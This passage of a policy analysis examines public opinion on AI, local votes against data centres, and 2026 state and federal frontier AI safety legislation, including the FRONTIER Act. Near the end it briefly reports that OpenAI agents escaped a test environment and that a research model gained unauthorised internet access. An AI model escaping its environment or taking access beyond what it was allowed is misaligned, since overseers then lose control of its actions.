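Downs added that laws and agencies created during the period of enthusiasm often outlast it. Supporters of a bill therefore have a reason to pass it quickly, while critics can reasonably worry that alarmed legislators will write a bad law that is hard to repeal.

### Concern since 2023

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and then barely changed, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

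Other questions produced different results. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. The exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters held this view by November 2026. Opinion may well have worsened, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Gallup also let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, which about half chose.

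Workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology has grown more clearly. In 2023, 22% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology would make their job obsolete. The figure was 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026 (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off, but this fear of job loss rose again in 2026.

### What kind of rules people prefer

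Most polls on regulation measure whether people want more of it, so legislators learn little from them about what to write. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between specific alternatives. In December 2025, respondents rated their agreement that AI required regulation at an average of 5.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and Americans averaged 5.4.

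They then took part in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three features:

- the aim was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation;
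- either governments or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

People's strongest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. Their preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety roughly 61% of the time.

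The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was too weak to rule out chance. Americans preferred government rules to company ones but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies write the rules. People who considered AI risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, so a serious incident could increase support for safety rules.

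These results support laws with binding safety duties over voluntary promises, at least in the United States. But the proposals did not mention costs, and none of the three subjects was catastrophic risk from frontier models. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so many of them probably had weak preferences. They also had to choose one, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would base their vote on the issue.

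### Why polls put AI's importance at 1%, 44% and 56%

Three well-known polls from autumn 2026 give very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. When Gallup asked Americans in September, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", 1% gave an answer that fell under "advancement of computers/technology". In October, 44% of registered voters told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI was very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of 16 issues. In November's NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

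Two other polls help explain the differences. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from just before the election, in which 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

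| Poll, 2026 | What people had to do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Name the country's most important problem in their own words | 1% named computers or technology | Gallup |
| Pew, October | Rate 16 issues separately | 44% called AI very important to their vote | Pew Research Center |
| NBC News, October | Name the country's most important issue | 3% named AI data centres | Reason |
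| NBC News exit poll, November | Rate one issue as a factor in their vote | 56% said crucial or major | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1% said AI | Mills |

Gallup's question requires people to think of AI themselves, and many think of something else first. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership. Gallup also sorts the answers into categories, so it may count someone who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment, and someone angry about electricity prices under the cost of living. The 1% figure therefore probably misses some concern about AI.

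The number of issues a person can pick seems to matter more than whether the poll names AI. Cygnal listed AI as an option, as Pew did, and almost nobody chose it. Pew set no limit, and adding up its percentages shows that the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important, so someone could sincerely call AI very important and still care more about seven other issues. Gallup also accepts more than one answer, but the average person gave only about 1.3.

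News reports also disagree about the subject of the exit poll question. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, it was about "AI and data centers", but Reason and CBS News describe it as about "AI data centers". If it named both subjects, the answers can't separate voters worried about chatbots from voters worried about their water supply. If it named only data centres, it did not directly measure concern about AI models. Either way, it doesn't show that 56% of voters cared strongly about AI safety.

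None of these polls measures how many people would switch candidates because of AI. A committed Democrat might call AI a major factor and still vote for the Democrat, whatever either candidate's position on it. The shares who answered "AI", 1% and 3%, are a closer estimate of how many people might vote mainly on the issue. Even 1% of voters could decide a close race, since each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. But they would have to want the same thing, and the answer "AI" doesn't show what they want.

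### The vote against data centres

Data centres quickly became an election issue. On 7 April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a rule requiring voter approval for special tax districts worth more than $10 million, which cities can use to support data centres (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026)). In Monterey Park, California, voters banned data centres. Governing reports that residents complained about noise, air pollution and electricity rates, and nobody ran a formal campaign against the ban.

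On 3 November voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 measures that voters approved to restrict data centres or express opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In 13 other contests voters rejected proposals that favoured data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. All of these votes were local, despite headlines such as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which added that all ten had voted for bans.

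The margins were often large. In Ohio, which had more of these measures than any other state, restrictions passed with 79% of the vote in Sunbury and 87% in Perry, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Campaigners usually organise a vote where a project has already angered people, so these towns aren't typical of the country. But national polls also found strong opposition. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

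Talking Points Memo (2026) published an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% were opposed. The researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

- 28% mentioned the environment, including water;
- 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise;
- 13% distrusted AI or the AI industry;
- 10% mentioned higher utility bills.

The last figure is surprisingly low, given that Reason calls electricity prices voters' primary concern and WVXU's reporter, Isabel Nissley, linked the Ohio results to the cost of living. The reason people write down for a pollster may differ from the one they mention when a campaign is talking about their bills.

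Data centres also benefit the places that accept them. A study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030, and the Chamber warns that communities with restrictions will lose jobs and tax revenue. In earlier CBS News polling, more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than hurt it. Many voters evidently did not think these benefits were worth the disruption. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

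Mancur Olson's theory helps explain why residents organised so well, because this time they were the small group with a lot to lose. The noise and construction affect one town, while users everywhere benefit from the extra computing power. A ballot measure also let residents act without waiting for a legislator.

### Did data centres decide elections?

The Democrats who replaced Republican governors in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. They were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't prove that opposing data centres won Democrats votes, because people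 who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's position.

Other causes were probably much more important. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on President Trump and attributes the Democrats' success largely to frustration about the economy. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress called attempts to present it as an AI election "wish-casting". In Reason, Christian Britschgi mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. He suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such advertising.

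Data centres could still have mattered in a few places. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had once promised to make the state the centre of AI development, stopped issuing permits for new data centres before the election but still lost. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, thought Abbott would have done better if he had changed his mind earlier, but doubted that he would have won.

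### From electricity bills to catastrophic risk

Some safety advocates hope that people who oppose data centres will also support rules for the AI models that run in them. Steinhauser said data centres represented voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and their anger about energy prices. The CBS exit poll gives this some support. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

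But a correlation between two attitudes doesn't show that one leads to the other. Someone who distrusts technology companies might dislike both data centres and AI for that reason. In the August survey, only 13% of people explained their opposition by saying they distrusted AI or its makers. One of them wanted AI to be "proven safe" before any large-scale use, which is close to what some frontier safety bills require. Far more people gave reasons, such as noise and water use, that would apply equally to a factory.

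The ballot measures did not address catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes rules on electricity demand, size, community input and timing. The most common rule in the Midwest was a limit based on power use, typically 25 megawatts. A developer could comply by building several smaller data centres or moving to another town, and neither would change how it tested its models. WVXU reports that most projects with permits will go ahead. Enough bans could slow AI development by making computing power scarce, but they would slow careful and careless developers alike.

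Companies could also satisfy many opponents without accepting any safety rules, by paying for their own power plants, recycling water and building further from houses. These changes would help residents, but many would then have no reason to oppose the industry. A campaign for audits that relied on their anger could lose their support.

Concern about jobs is an equally uncertain source of support. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would take over the careers they were starting. The frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would not help them, because lost jobs don't count as catastrophic harm. Mamo acknowledged that there were not yet good policies to offer these workers. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people's occupation had no significant effect on their support for regulation, although they suggest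 this could be because workers of all kinds share the same fears.

There is little direct evidence on whether local complaints displace concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic risk did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms, but they did not test the reverse. Displacement seems more likely among legislators than voters. A voter can worry about both, but a committee has limited time, and a politician who wants to look tough on AI can oppose a data centre without learning how to regulate a model. Researchers could test whether the two causes help each other by showing some survey respondents an article about data centres, then asking all of them whether they would vote for a candidate who supported safety audits.

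### A gap between the parties

Until 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the shares were almost equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

In October 2026, 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who preferred Republicans. Part of this 20-point gap is not specific to AI. Democratic voters called an average of 9.4 out of 16 issues very important, compared with 7.3 for Republican voters, a gap of about 13 points on the average issue. Supporters of the party out of power are commonly more dissatisfied. The AI gap was larger than average, but far smaller than the 51-point gap on environment and climate policy.

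Republicans were also less enthusiastic about data centres than their leaders were. Among voters who preferred Republican candidates, 44% disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, 14% liked such politicians and 42% didn't mind either way. Of the voters who preferred Democrats, 75% disliked such politicians. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford University saw little difference between Republican and Democratic areas in the votes on restrictions.

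Politicians could widen the partisan gap, as they seem to have done with climate change. Trump kept promoting data centres and told Americans they could do without them if they wanted to live in "squalor", while many Democrats campaigned against them. Climate Power, which campaigns for climate action, said a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The group had an interest in this result, but if Democrats believe it, they have a reason to keep the parties' positions far apart. Republican voters might then start to see any AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

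So far, though, Republican candidates have had different incentives on data centres than on climate. A Republican who supported a climate bill could lose a primary, but the danger in supporting data centres seemed to be in the general election. The party's Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who later lost. Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, both turned against data centres as opposition grew.

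Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found no clear link between ideology and support for AI regulation, which is also encouraging for supporters of bipartisan rules. But they measured ideology through economic views, such as attitudes to public ownership, and did so before the 2026 campaign. Agreement about data centres wouldn't guarantee agreement about safety laws either, since a Republican can oppose a local data centre and still vote against federal audits of AI developers.

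## Lawmaking in 2026 and the Congress elected in November

Legislators were writing rules for AI models while voters were turning against data centres. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on outside checks of AI developers, and two members of Congress wrote the most detailed federal frontier AI safety bill so far. The bill had not reached the House floor by early December.

### Audits in Illinois, voluntary checks in California

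Illinois's SB 315 copies most of its duties from California's SB 53 and adds yearly outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction, according to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The three states have about 20% of the country's population, but legislators estimate that they make up 40% of its AI market. Three similar state laws were probably the next best outcome for companies that could not get a single standard from Congress.

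A representative of the companies' trade group, TechNet, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company followed its safety plan, so the objection is weaker than it would be if they had to judge whether the plan was good enough. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a developer could pass the audit with a plan that left its model dangerous.

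Companies also have time to prepare. The ban on false statements starts in January 2027, and the requirements for safety plans, audits and reporting incidents within 72 hours start a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argues that the law has a bigger weakness. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Auditors could then compete to cause developers the least trouble, restrained only by the risk of a lawsuit.

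California has started to address this problem with SB 813, which passed in September and lets organisations ask a state agency to designate them as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer has to hire one, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. The nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for such verifiers and wants them to compete for business. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The first designations under SB 813 are due by 2028, when developers covered by the Illinois law will need auditors, although state designation may inspire more confidence than a verifier's methods deserve.

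Other states have been more cautious. Connecticut set up a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, and Virginia told a commission to study the idea.

### Retreats in Colorado and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination and covered companies that made or used AI for important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education. Consumer and labour groups supported it, while technology companies and other businesses lobbied to change it. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. Legislators later postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business.

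The frontier laws affect only a handful of developers, but Colorado's original law would have reached ordinary employers, lenders and landlords, so its costs were spread much more widely and its opponents had allies in every district. The retreat is weak evidence about whether a frontier AI safety law could survive in Colorado.

Utah's HB 286 was much closer to the laws that passed elsewhere. The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and have child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then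 died in the Senate.

Fiefia says he withdrew the bill and will reintroduce it in the coming session, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things decide a primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning.

### The White House changes course

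The letter to Utah was part of a wider effort to stop state rules. On 20 March the White House published a framework asking Congress for the national standard that Executive Order 14365 had called for. Republicans also considered attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Child-safety groups had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, so combining the two might have divided the opposition.

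Federal agencies had weaker tools. The Justice Department task force that the executive order created has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute.

The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to prepare a policy statement on state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The theory is that such laws force companies to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. This argument might apply to a discrimination law like Colorado's, but it hardly fits the frontier laws, which require companies to publish plans and report incidents. A policy statement also wouldn't bind the courts. By June the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

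By then Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the debate in Washington. President Trump's order in early June invited developers to let the National Security Agency test their models' hacking abilities before release. On 12 June the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos that the company had released three days earlier. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public.

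An administration that had resisted binding safety rules had therefore imposed a stricter restriction than anything in the state laws. It used powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no hearing first. Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was justified, but argues that it showed why Congress should write a proper procedure.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a draft of their Great American AI Act on 4 June. It offered federal safety duties in exchange for a freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Both would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill.

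Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and submit to audits every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, would have licensed the auditors and received $300 million over three years. Bullock thought the proposal was much stronger than the state laws because it let federal officials write detailed rules. For example, Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones plan, but federal officials could have set a minimum standard.

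Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good, because the freeze was too broad. Courts often look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down parts of a California law on pigs too weak to walk, including a ban on selling their meat. The court decided that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a child-safety rule for chatbots if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. The draft could therefore have blocked many laws that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

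Groups that disagreed on most other issues opposed the draft. The House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Labour unions and 203 state legislators from 42 states also opposed the freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

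On the right, Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". The trade group NetChoice objected instead to the audits, which it said could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Two other trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

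### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The table is based on the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Each group of developers must also meet the duties in the rows above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
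| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Let a licensed organisation judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

The spending test narrows the gap left by the state laws' revenue threshold, because a developer that spends billions but sells little would probably count as large.

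After an assessment, the bill gives the developer 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations. The verifier then gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the assessment. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection would also remove the fear of lawsuits that Bullock thought might restrain careless auditors, so the system would depend heavily on strict licensing.

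The Secretary could suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its public release. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison. But this procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to issue another order like the Fable 5 one, although officials could still claim to be acting for another reason.

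The sponsors narrowed preemption to outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, according to Trahan's office. Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

The narrower preemption would also be permanent, because the July bill sets no end date. Some accounts still attach the June draft's three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, and Fiefia criticised it in December, arguing that three years was "a lifetime in AI". The sponsors aimed the ban on "new substantive obligations" at all three frontier safety laws, though its wording might seem to spare existing state laws.

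Several supporters still wanted changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to Trahan's office. The request is reasonable, because the Commerce Department would first have to write rules and license verifiers.

### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption. Ten days later she had still not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

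Floor preemption addresses the main Democratic objection but gives companies much less of what they wanted, because developers would have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, estimates that full preemption would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

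A compromise may still be possible. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that the industry's aim was a consistent national standard and that preemption was only a means to it. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. States would have less reason to add rules to a strong federal law, though they still could, and companies might not accept a law that strong.

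### Which events moved lawmakers

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major laws become possible when officials notice a problem, someone has a solution ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. A crisis can attract attention, but the opportunity may pass before anyone has drafted a workable bill.

Thomas Birkland developed the idea of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997), which covered hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Part of his definition is that the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. A focusing event's effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use it.

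The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 made Congress settle a dispute about preemption much like the one over AI. Legislators had argued for more than a decade about oil spill liability, partly over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep those laws.

Claude Mythos Preview only partly fits the theory, because no disaster had occurred and Anthropic knew about the danger before the public did. The clearest result was executive action, since Trump's June order and the restrictions on Fable 5 both followed within about two months. Mythos also helped the Great American AI Act, because it led Trahan to join. In Illinois, the House sponsor of SB 315 cited the model as evidence of real danger, but most of the bill's text had already come from California. The event helped most where someone already had a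 solution, as Kingdon would predict.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had been revising it since June, before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, but the escape gave them a timely argument for the bill. When they introduced it that week, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

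Anthropic and OpenAI acted sooner than Congress. In September, under public and political pressure, they promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic let in six staff from the evaluator METR in October. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, but kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Kalkar and colleagues warn that disputes over publishing results already threaten the evaluators' independence.

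OpenAI's pauses led mainly to further voluntary measures. The company suspended some training for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without live internet access and requires a safety review before staff can use them.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raising each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with them but said this measure would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Even with a better measure, a company could abandon the agreement when a competitor moved ahead.

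The responses differed in speed partly because a company can change its own rules in a day and a president can sign an order alone, but a bill needs many people's consent. Voluntary measures can reduce the pressure for a law, but they can also make one easier to pass, as published safety plans did for SB 53. Three overlapping events in an election year are too few to test the theory properly. Incident-reporting laws could also change how the theory applies to AI, because companies often decide whether the public hears about a near miss.

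### The votes in 2027

With 56 senators, Democrats will need four Republicans to end debate. Two Republicans have already sponsored AI safety bills. Chuck Grassley wrote one to protect whistleblowers, and Josh Hawley wrote one with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to test advanced models. Their bills suggest that 60 votes are possible, though neither senator has to support Trahan's version.

Overriding a veto would take many more Republican votes. If every member votes, an override needs 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, with the 259 House seats they had secured by 1 December, up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails", but told foreign leaders two weeks later that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A bill with the support of four Republican senators would therefore probably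 still need his consent, which gives the White House a strong say over preemption.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their authority, Lau and colleagues report. Select committees can investigate and attract attention, but they usually can't send bills to the floor, so the Energy and Commerce Committee would probably keep control of the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

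A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus already has more than two dozen House members from both parties. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write bills. When an AI system malfunctions, they also plan to find out what happened from contacts in industry and government. The caucus could help members draft a response while they are still paying attention to an incident, though caucuses can't issue subpoenas or approve legislation.

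Congress seems closer to acting on other AI issues. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with provisions to protect electricity customers from data centre costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Party leaders in the House also want the annual defence bill to include limits on chip exports. Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law by January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

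States may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and the sponsor of Illinois's law has named medical care and education as subjects for further work.

### The lawsuit against AI companies

Some advocates are trying the courts instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

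A lawsuit avoids the filibuster and the president's veto, but it faces other obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must generally show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which is hard when the catastrophe hasn't happened. They might point to smaller losses, but those would hardly justify stopping the work of five companies. Judges also tend to leave complicated questions of economic policy to legislators.

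The plaintiffs could benefit from the case even if they lose. If it survives the companies' first attempts to dismiss it, they may be able to demand internal documents about risk, as the states did from tobacco companies in the 1990s. But if the plaintiffs use executives' warnings against them, company lawyers may advise the executives to stop warning the public.
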